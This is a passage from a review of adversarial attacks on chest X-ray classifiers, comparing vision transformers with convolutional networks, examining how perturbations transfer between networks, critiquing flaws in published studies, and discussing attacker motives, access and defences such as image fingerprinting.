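| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

The transformer was nine points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet under AutoAttack, but replacing one function in the ResNet eliminated the difference. Conversely, when Bai and colleagues trained the transformer with the ResNet's optimizer and without strong augmentation, its accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%, about the same as the ordinary ResNet's.

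This may also help explain why ConvNeXt did so well among adversarially trained networks on skin images, since it uses GELU too. However, EfficientNet-B2 also has a smooth activation function and was especially hard to defend in that comparison, so smoothness alone does not make a network easy to defend.

Differences in training also explained a large gap in accuracy under a visible attack that pastes textured patches onto photographs. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. Training the ResNet with two of the transformer's augmentations raised its accuracy to 52.4%. Most of the gain came from CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and so resembles the attack.

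Adversarial training of a transformer can also fail. With the default settings, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. It reached about 44% when Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentations gradually over the first ten epochs. Medical researchers who use the same training settings for every network could easily mistake such a failure for a weakness of transformers.

Bai and colleagues still found transformers better on unusual but unattacked images, such as corrupted or stylized photographs, and attributed this to self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes that attention is the main cause and identifies other parts of the transformer design that help. Handling such images is a different ability from withstanding FGSM or PGD.

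### Six networks for tuberculosis screening

Lee and colleagues compared three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet v3) with three transformers (ViT-Base, DeiT and DISTL). All six classify radiographs as healthy, tuberculosis or COVID-19. DISTL is trained partly on labels that a teacher network assigns to unlabelled images. The researchers cropped every radiograph to the lungs and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained and tested the networks on two collections, one with mostly COVID-19 images and one with more balanced classes.

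The white-box attacks had a budget of 0.02, and the iterative ones ran for 20 steps. The transfer attacks used a DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.05. These are the white-box accuracies in percent, with MIM as the momentum variant of BIM:

| Data | Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly imbalanced | ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
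| | DenseNet-121 | 97.6 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 40.3 |
| | MobileNet | 98.5 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| | ViT-Base | 96.2 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| | DeiT | 98.2 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| | DISTL | 98.8 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| More balanced | ResNet-50 | 94.9 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 93.8 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| | MobileNet | 94.3 | 46.6 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
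| | ViT-Base | 94.2 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| | DeiT | 95.2 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 46.5 |
| | DISTL | 93.6 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 21.7 | 21.1 |

On the highly imbalanced data, the convolutional networks seem far more robust, with an average accuracy of 43% over the four attacks, compared with 23% for the transformers. ViT-Base's F1 score fell to 0.067 under FGSM, while DenseNet-121's stayed between 0.42 and 0.47 across the attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest that pixel changes disrupt self-attention more easily because it relies on global context, and that local filters keep convolutional networks more stable.

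This result reversed on the more balanced dataset, where ViT-Base kept an F1 of 0.46 to 0.52 and DenseNet-121 only 0.09 to 0.19. On average, the transformers kept 31% accuracy and the convolutional networks 26%. If global attention had caused ViT-Base's collapse on the first dataset, it should have caused a similar collapse on the second.

The attacks also fail the usual checks. Lee and colleagues write that multi-step attacks consistently did more damage than FGSM, but BIM did less damage than FGSM in seven of the twelve rows. The largest discrepancy is for ResNet-50 on the more balanced data, where FGSM left about 5 of 1,031 images correctly classified and BIM left about 552. PGD, which is almost the same algorithm as BIM, left about 217, so BIM's search must have gone badly wrong.

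An attacker can choose the most damaging method, so the lowest accuracy in a row is an upper limit on the network's robustness. If the attacks search poorly, that limit can be far too high, so it can't be used to rank the networks. Ma and colleagues reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0% with changes of at most one shade. The budget of 0.02 is about 5 shades if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, or about 1 shade if they are normalized. Either way, working iterative attacks should probably have come much closer to 0% here.

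The transfer attacks sometimes did more damage than the white-box attacks. On ResNet-50 with the more balanced data, MIM reduced accuracy to 23.4% as a white-box attack and to 1.7% as a transfer attack. The transfer attack had 2.5 times the budget, so this comparison alone does not prove an error.

The results for MobileNet and DeiT on the more balanced data are harder to explain. Their accuracy varied by no more than 1.5 points across attacks, and all eight white-box accuracies equal the corresponding transfer accuracies to three decimal places, even though the attacks used different gradients and budgets. Something other than the attacks may have lowered accuracy from about 95% to 46%. For example, if the software skipped normalization for the attacked images, accuracy could fall by about the same amount under every attack.

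Lee and colleagues say the highly imbalanced test set has 2,024 images when they report clean performance, but their ResNet-50 confusion matrix for that set contains 3,683 correct classifications.

Their results with defences do not help to rank the families either. On the highly imbalanced data, the detector's accuracy under BIM was 98% for DenseNet-121, 81% for ViT-Base and 76% for MobileNet, but these scores cover only the images it accepts, and the share it rejects could differ just as much. Adversarial training seemed to make ResNet-50 worse, as its accuracy under PGD was 39.6%, compared with 47.2% without a defence. Either that training failed or the attack on the undefended network was too weak.

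### Networks with no medical training

Curl and colleagues report a much clearer difference on CheXpert. White-box attacks on ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin had a mean success rate of 100%, as did attacks transferred within the family. For VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, the mean rates were 79.6% for white-box attacks and 52.8% for transfer attacks.

All seven networks were trained only on ImageNet photographs, so they never learned to identify a pneumothorax. If a network kept its original last layer, it could only choose among photograph categories, none of which is a correct label for a radiograph. If that layer was replaced with one that produces 14 disease scores, the new layer's weights were random.

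Curl and colleagues count every wrong answer after the perturbation as a success, even if the network was already wrong before it. An untrained network might give almost every radiograph the same answer. If that answer never matches the label, the success rate is 100% before any attack, and if it matches half of the labels, the rate is 50%. Such luck could account for much of the difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

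The effect of the perturbation budget supports this explanation. Averaged over CheXpert and three other medical datasets, the success rate of transfer attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box success was also flat, at 93.1% to 94.1%, but those attacks may already have reached their full effect at the smallest budget. Transfer success could still have risen by more than 20 points, and a budget 16 times as large should have raised it somewhat. A likely reason it stayed flat is that most of the errors existed before the attack, and a run with a budget of zero would have shown how many did.

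On CheXpert, the white-box attacks raised the error rate of convolutional networks by 27 percentage points more than the transfer attacks did, so they changed some answers, but those answers were not diagnoses. Curl and colleagues suggest that CheXpert's multiple labels make transfer between convolutional networks harder, but this does not explain why the same labels caused no difficulty with transformers.

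### One transformer on two kinds of image

Without these two comparisons, the most useful evidence comes from a single ViT-B/16. Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, trained it to distinguish tuberculosis from normal radiographs in a collection of 7,000 images. They attacked it with FGSM, BIM, PGD, Auto-PGD and the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023), in *SEDA*, reused the same trained transformer. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, and they report these accuracies under attack:

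| Budget | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (0.8 shades) | 91.6% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| 0.03 (7.7 shades) | 55.7% | 32.6% | 23.8% |

At the larger budget of 0.03, the stronger attacks reduce accuracy more, as expected, and the transformer is clearly vulnerable. Its accuracy was nine points lower under Auto-PGD than under PGD, so PGD had not found the worst perturbations. Auto-PGD may not have found them either, so the transformer's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 23.8%.

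At a perturbation budget of 0.003, Almalik and colleagues' transformer lost only about four or five points, whereas Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell below 1% under PGD at a smaller budget. This is limited evidence that transformers are less vulnerable, because the tasks differ and Almalik and colleagues attacked no convolutional network on the tuberculosis images.

They also trained a ViT-B/16 on photographs of the retina, and it had no such resistance. At 0.003, BIM reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 0.3% and Auto-PGD reduced it to 0%. With the same architecture, changing the images and task thus changed accuracy under Auto-PGD by more than 90 points. Such changes could easily also explain a difference between a transformer on one chest X-ray task and a ResNet on another.

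The Carlini-Wagner attack, which should reach 0% on any classifier, left 47.8% accuracy on the radiographs and 9.0% on the retinal images. The constant $c$, which Almalik and colleagues set to 2, may have been too small. Suppose an image has a margin $m$ between its two logits, and the shortest perturbation that removes this margin has length $L$. If the margin changes linearly, the attack succeeds only when

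$$c \ge \frac{2L^2}{m}$$

With $c=2$ and a margin of 4, the Carlini-Wagner attack would fail on any image that needs a perturbation longer than 2. The tuberculosis classifier probably needs longer perturbations than the retinal one, since it also withstood Auto-PGD better. This would explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack failed more often on radiographs. The limit would not apply if the software increased $c$ after each failure.

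### Inside the transformer

Almalik and colleagues also measured how far an attack moves the tokens in each of the transformer's blocks, the repeated units that contain self-attention. Tokens in the early blocks stayed close to their clean values, and the distance grew towards the last blocks. They used this finding to build a defence called SEViT, which trains a small classifier on the tokens of each of the first five blocks and combines these classifiers' predictions with the transformer's normal output by voting.

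On the radiographs, SEViT lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 94.6% but raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 47.8% to 93.6%. Even adding one randomly chosen early classifier to the normal output helped, giving 72.8% accuracy under FGSM at 0.03, 66.2% under PGD, 62.4% under BIM and 60.1% under Auto-PGD.

The attacker in these tests knew the transformer but not the added early classifiers. An attacker who knew about them could include them in the loss, but Almalik and colleagues left a full white-box test to later work. The growth in distance may not be specific to transformers, because small differences can grow from layer to layer in any deep network.

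Studies disagree about how stable transformers' internal features are. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* found transformers orders of magnitude more robust than convolutional networks on tissue images, although the two performed similarly on clean images. It links this robustness to more stable internal representations of the clinical categories.

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, found that tiny changes can move a transformer's representation almost anywhere. They began with an image $x_0$ and chose a target image $x_{tg}$ from another class. Then they used gradient descent to minimize

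$$\tfrac12\,\big\|f(x_0+\delta)-f(x_{tg})\big\|^2$$

where $f$ is the embedding, the list of numbers from which the last layer makes its classification. After each step, they clipped the perturbation to its budget, as PGD does. If the two embeddings become equal, the classifier has to give both images the same answer, however different they look.

On retinal photographs, an attack with a perturbation budget of 0.02 cut one transformer's accuracy from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. The model assigned about three quarters of the altered images to the target's class. The altered images' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target's embedding and 0.34 to their original embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. Raising the budget to 0.10 barely changed accuracy further.

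These experiments show how an attack can succeed even if self-attention combines information from the whole image. The classifier uses only the final embedding, and small coordinated changes to the image can move that embedding to another class, so the attack does not have to hide the disease in every patch. But Shams and colleagues did not test radiographs or purely convolutional networks, and they expect the same weakness in any model that maps images to embeddings in a similar way. Their result therefore does not show that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

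### Foundation models

A foundation model learns general features from a very large dataset before it is adapted to a particular task. Many medical foundation models use vision transformers, but recent tests of them mostly leave out the four attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of image disturbance to models that answer questions about medical images. The medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. A model that withstands ordinary disturbances may still fail under PGD, because an attack searches for the most damaging change within a size limit.

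*CoDA* (2026) searched for combinations of realistic image-processing changes that reduce the accuracy of CLIP-style models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. X-rays seemed more vulnerable than CT or MRI scans, and some combinations that included distortion succeeded almost every time. These changes can affect the whole appearance of the image, so their success rates are not comparable with those of attacks under an L∞ budget.

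*SafeMed-R1* (2025) used PGD to attack models that answer questions about eight kinds of medical image, including X-rays. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' overall accuracy fell to about 25% under attack, which guessing would match if each question had four possible answers. Adversarial fine-tuning preserved much more of the performance. The overall figure doesn't measure a chest X-ray classifier's robustness, because the models generate text and the figure combines X-rays with skin, eye and microscope images.

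*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* shows that one faint noise pattern can degrade several pathology foundation models, including some that were not used to compute it. If a similar pattern exists for chest X-rays, it could affect many classifiers built on the same foundation model.

Recent work on chest X-ray classifiers does not fill the gap either, because all three networks that Pal and colleagues attacked in August 2026 were convolutional.

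## Do attacks computed on one network work on another?

Attacks computed on one network often work on another, but they are usually less effective than white-box attacks of the same size. On chest X-rays, the drop in effectiveness depends mainly on how similar the two networks are in architecture, starting weights and training data.

### Why perturbations transfer

Two linear classifiers are enough to show the principle. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight in the surrogate, and the target's weight has the same sign at a share $q$ of the pixels. If agreement does not depend on the size of the weights, the target's logit falls by about

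$$\varepsilon\, n\, \bar w\,(2q-1)$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\bar w$ the target's mean absolute weight. In the earlier example, a white-box change of one shade lowered the logit by 1.97. If the signs agree at only 55% of the pixels, the same change lowers it by 0.20. That is a tenth of the white-box effect, but still 22 times the typical effect of random noise. To hide the pneumothorax, the attacker would need about ten shades instead of one.

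Attacks transfer between real networks because the networks learn the same task from similar images. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) showed that this transfer is not guaranteed. A linear and a quadratic model of handwritten digits shared more than 60% of their adversarial examples. The researchers then added to the images an artificial pattern that only the quadratic model could use. Small changes still fooled each model, but the same changes no longer fooled both. Flipping two central pixels was enough to fool the quadratic model, while ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear one.

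Architecture also affects transfer because it influences which patterns a network learns. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer between networks of the same architecture trained on different data as the easiest, followed by transfer between architectures and then between tasks. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the attacked network has to make one particular error. According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a large study of photographs found that targeted examples did not transfer between architectures, although attacks computed on several surrogate networks at once have since had some success.

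### Four networks on CheXpert

The fullest set of transfer results for chest X-rays is still that of Rao and colleagues from 2020. They trained DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, VGG16 and Inception-v3 to detect atelectasis, an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion, with "no finding" as a sixth label. They then attacked every network with perturbations from every other. The table gives the mean AUC under PGD and, after the slash, under FGSM:

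| Perturbation computed on | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 / 0.47 | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.40 / 0.47 |
| VGG16 | 0.15 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.34 | 0.37 / 0.60 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.20 |

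White-box PGD reduced AUCs to between 0.03 and 0.09, and white-box FGSM reduced them to between 0.20 and 0.34. Transferred PGD examples did less damage than white-box PGD, but those computed on VGG16 still reduced the AUCs of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 to about 0.15. Examples computed on Inception-v3 left the other three networks with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

Inception's architecture or its image size could explain that, and the table can't separate the two. Inception took images of 299 by 299 pixels, while the other networks took images of 224 by 224, so perturbations had to be resized to move between Inception and the others. Shrinking a perturbation averages neighbouring pixels, which would wipe out part of a fine pattern. Perturbations made on Inception had to be shrunk, and they did transfer somewhat worse than those enlarged to attack it.

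The perturbation budget is also a problem. The unit of ε = 0.3 is unclear, but even the smaller likely reading lets each pixel change by about 17 shades of gray, and noise of that size may harm a classifier by itself. Transferred FGSM left the AUC between 0.47 and 0.60 for all twelve pairs, as expected if the perturbation mostly hid the anatomy. However, noise alone can't explain an AUC of 0.15.

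Rao and colleagues also ran the momentum variant MI-FGSM and two other variants of PGD. The distributionally adversarial attack (DAA) computes perturbations for a whole batch of images together, and DII-FGSM randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient. All three lowered the AUC more than plain PGD did in all twelve pairs. Averaged over the pairs, the AUC was 0.50 under FGSM, 0.36 under PGD, 0.33 under MI-FGSM, 0.31 under DII-FGSM and 0.30 under DAA. A study that tests transfer using only plain PGD will therefore tend to understate the risk.

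An attacker with several surrogates can average their logits and attack the average. The parts of the gradient that the networks share then add up, and the parts peculiar to one network partly cancel. Rao and colleagues did this with three networks at a time and tested the examples on the fourth. Here are the resulting AUCs beside those for the most damaging single surrogate:

| Target | PGD, best single surrogate | PGD, three surrogates | DII-FGSM, best single surrogate | DII-FGSM, three surrogates |
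|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

With plain PGD, the ensemble did slightly more damage than the best single surrogate, except on VGG16, where it gave no improvement. Matching the best surrogate is still useful, because the attacker would not know in advance which one it is. With DII-FGSM, the ensemble did far more damage to VGG16 and Inception-v3, which had been the two most resistant networks. FGSM gained little from the ensemble except against DenseNet-121, where the AUC was 0.37. Curl and colleagues also found that ensembles transferred best, though on networks not trained on medical data.

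Rao and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which did not perform well on their multi-label task. They suspect the attacks were too weak or unsuited to multiple labels.

Two defences reduced the damage, apparently at a much smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.88 on clean images and at least 0.80 under every attack, white-box or transferred. But FGSM examples computed on ResNet-50 lowered its AUC more (to 0.84) than those computed on the model itself (to 0.86), so the one-step white-box attack did not find the worst case. The other defence, pixel deflection, replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. On DenseNet-121, it kept the AUC near 0.69 under attack, but the AUC on clean images was only 0.70. The attacks in that test did not account for the deflection.

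### Shared starting weights

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) examines what determines whether attacks transfer. Its chest X-ray experiments used two of the same architectures, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, on ChestX-ray14, which has labels for 14 diseases and "no finding". Both networks used images downsampled to 256 by 256 pixels, which avoids the mismatch in Rao and colleagues' study. The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 shades.

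They also included a control that most of this research lacks. They shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. At a budget of 2.5 shades, the shuffled noise left the AUC at its clean value of 0.75, while the real perturbations lowered it to 0.55 (FGSM) and 0.57 (PGD). At three times that budget, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the AUC by 0.03. This partly supports the suspicion that some of the damage in Rao and colleagues' table, which used a larger budget, comes from noise regardless of its pattern.

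The main experiment varied the starting weights. Some networks began from weights learned on ImageNet photographs and others from random weights. "Same architecture" here means a separately trained network of the same design, so none of these are white-box results:

| Target | Surrogate | AUC, same architecture | AUC, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.31 | 0.50 |
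| Pre-trained | Random start | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Random start | Pre-trained | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Clean AUCs were 0.78 with pre-training and 0.75 without. When the two networks had the same architecture, attacks caused a moderate loss in AUC without pre-training, but reversed the ranking of images when both networks were pre-trained. Pre-training both networks also increased the damage when their architectures differed. Bortsova and colleagues think pre-trained networks end up with similar decision boundaries, partly because they start from identical weights and partly because they keep features learned from photographs. Identical weights can't fully explain the effect, since DenseNet and Inception do not share any.

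The results for other kinds of image fit the idea that networks retain features from pre-training. Pre-training improved clean performance most on retinal photographs, where attacks transferred between pre-trained networks of the same architecture reduced the AUC to 0.00. On tissue images, pre-training did not improve clean performance and reduced transfer.

I would not put all of the effect on radiographs down to similarity, however.

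When the architectures differed, attacks computed on a randomly initialized surrogate lowered the AUC of a pre-trained target by 0.19 and that of a randomly initialized target by only 0.11, even though the pre-trained target was less similar to the surrogate. Pre-training may therefore also make the target itself more vulnerable to attacks on radiographs.

### Training data and architecture

Bortsova and colleagues started all networks from random weights, split the training patients into two halves, and trained the target on one half. Attacks computed on a surrogate with the same architecture lowered the target's AUC from 0.75 to 0.48 when the surrogate was trained on the same half, to 0.56 when it was trained on the other half, and to 0.59 when it was trained on only half of that other half. When the surrogate had a different architecture, the AUC fell to 0.64, 0.65 and 0.69, respectively.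 On chest X-rays, changing the architecture therefore protected the target more than changing the training data, and changing both protected it little more than changing the architecture alone.

Transferred attacks barely affected targets trained on just 3,989 images without pre-training. Their AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.63 when the surrogate was trained on other patients. A clean AUC of 0.64 is poor, so this result does little to support using small datasets. With pre-training, the clean AUC was 0.69 and fell to 0.58 under attacks computed on a network with the same architecture.

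The experiments did not show either architecture to be clearly more robust. Inception-v3 was more vulnerable on average on radiographs, but the difference largely disappeared with pre-training. In Rao and colleagues' study, Inception looked comparatively resistant to transferred attacks, possibly in part because it received larger images there, although the datasets and budgets also differed.

Neither FGSM nor PGD consistently transfers better. In Bortsova and colleagues' sweep, FGSM was stronger at 1.3 shades (0.61 against 0.65), the two were level at 3.8 shades, and PGD was stronger at 7.7 (0.45 against 0.52). The changes were visible by 7.7 shades, and the researchers could see a subtle change at 2.5 when they compared radiographs side by side, though they did not test this with radiologists. They conclude that medical classifiers may not be very easy to attack without access to the model,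 in contrast to the white-box results of Ma and colleagues.

Most other transfer figures for chest X-rays come from conditions more favourable to the attacker. Bortsova and colleagues found that all earlier medical studies they knew of had trained the surrogate and target networks on the same data. Outside medicine, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) report in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that supposedly black-box methods often rely on the target's training data or its number of classes.

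### Later studies

Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, computed FGSM and PGD examples on a ResNet-50 that separates COVID-19 from normal radiographs, and tried them on an EfficientNet-B0. They conclude that ResNet-50's depth and shortcuts make it more robust. These are the accuracies in percent:

| ε | ResNet-50, white-box FGSM | ResNet-50, white-box PGD | EfficientNet-B0, transferred FGSM | EfficientNet-B0, transferred PGD |
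|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.6 | 96.1 | 79.2 | 95.0 |
| 0.05 | 68.4 | 84.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| 0.1 | 50.6 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The results do not support that conclusion. White-box PGD did less damage than FGSM at every budget, so its search probably failed, and the transferred examples did more damage to EfficientNet-B0 than to the network they were computed on. From ε = 0.05 upwards, EfficientNet-B0 classified every image as COVID-19, so its 50% accuracy only reflects the equal number of COVID-19 and normal images. A perturbation that transferred properly would cause errors in both classes, whereas noise or a mistake in preparing the images could make the network give the same answer every time. A test with shuffled noise would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The number of images in the PGD tests also varied, with 3,315 at the smallest budget, 2,220 at the next and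 5,259 at the largest.

A second EfficientNet-B0, trained to detect pneumonia, marked no COVID-19 images as positive at any budget. Akhtom and colleagues interpret this as vulnerability to transferred attacks, but because the network was trained for a different task, it may have missed those images even without an attack.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether attackers should choose a robust surrogate, using 68 defended classifiers of small photographs ranked by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. With nine attacks, a surrogate's rank had no significant influence on how well the adversarial examples computed on it transferred. If this also holds for radiographs, the white-box robustness of a published chest X-ray classifier is a poor predictor of its usefulness to an attacker.

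*Medusa* (2025) extends the argument about shared components to systems that retrieve related images and reports before answering a medical question. Its attack uses an ensemble of medical and general-purpose surrogates, on the grounds that many deployed systems represent images much as public models do. The pre-training results make this plausible, but these systems are not classifiers. For classifiers, *LatAtk*, which presents a transfer attack focused on the diseased area, still describes research on medical images as limited. Nobody seems to have used vision transformers to repeat Bortsova and colleagues' experiment on chest X-rays.

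### Who would alter a radiograph?

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) identify motives for attacks, most of them within health care. An insurer may require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before it pays, which gives a provider a reason to influence the algorithm. A company could alter post-treatment images in a trial to make its drug seem to work. Some motives are less selfish. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs a treatment might want to get past an automatic refusal. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* adds that researchers might manipulate data to make their own model look better.

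Finlayson and colleagues argue that such incentives already affect billing, where some providers routinely choose codes for more expensive services than they performed. But they had found no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care by 2019, and no confirmed case involving a chest X-ray classifier seems to have emerged since. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an anonymous web page, describes such an attack at an English hospital trust. It names neither the trust nor the supplier, and no independent source appears to confirm it, so it should not count as a known case.

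Radiology departments already face ordinary cyberattacks, and Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports on new security guidelines written in response. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo imagines a future blackmailer who corrupts a small part of a hospital's images and charges for a list of the genuine ones. Neither that attack nor a fabricated radiograph would require a classifier's gradients. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a test in which 17 radiologists, once warned about the fakes, told real from synthetic X-rays with 75% accuracy. A fraudster may find it easier to submit a fake image, or another patient's, than to compute a perturbation.

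### What access the attacker needs

A white-box attack on a hospital's classifier requires the trained weights, the exact preprocessing steps, and a way to change the image before it reaches the classifier. Many hospitals buy their classifiers from suppliers. In England, for example, a programme launched in 2023 funded chest-diagnostic AI in 66 hospital trusts, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. An outsider would not normally have the weights of a commercial product, though staff at the supplier might. If a hospital uses a public classifier unchanged, anyone can download the weights.

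An attacker using a transfer attack does not need the target network's weights but still has to alter the image. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on unprotected servers. But being able to view an image does not mean an attacker can replace it in a hospital's records. An insider with legitimate access to the images would face fewer obstacles.

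The chance that an attack causes harm can be written as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt})\cdot P(\text{access})\cdot P(\text{error})\cdot P(\text{unnoticed})$$

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. White-box studies estimate only the chance of an error, and only for an attacker who knows the network fully. An accuracy of 0% in such a study is a worst case for the tested budget, provided the attack's search worked, and does not predict that a hospital's classifier will fail on every image. Worst cases are still worth knowing because weights can leak and a supplier can't be sure which surrogates an attacker has.

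Bortsova and colleagues recommend making surrogates harder to build by disclosing less about a product's design and relying less on standard architectures, public data and ImageNet weights. They recommend this only alongside real defences, and they do not want suppliers to keep their evaluation methods secret. On their radiographs, giving up pre-training would have lowered clean AUC by 0.03 and raised AUC under attacks computed on a matching surrogate from 0.31 to 0.48, which is still useless for diagnosis.

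Finlayson and colleagues suggest a safeguard that does not depend on which network the classifier uses. The hospital's system would compute a digital fingerprint of each image at capture and store it securely. Comparing it with the fingerprint of the image that reaches the classifier would reveal even a change of one shade in one pixel. The comparison has to come before any resizing or conversion to 8 bits, since those steps also change the fingerprint, and it can't detect tampering that happened before the first fingerprint was computed.
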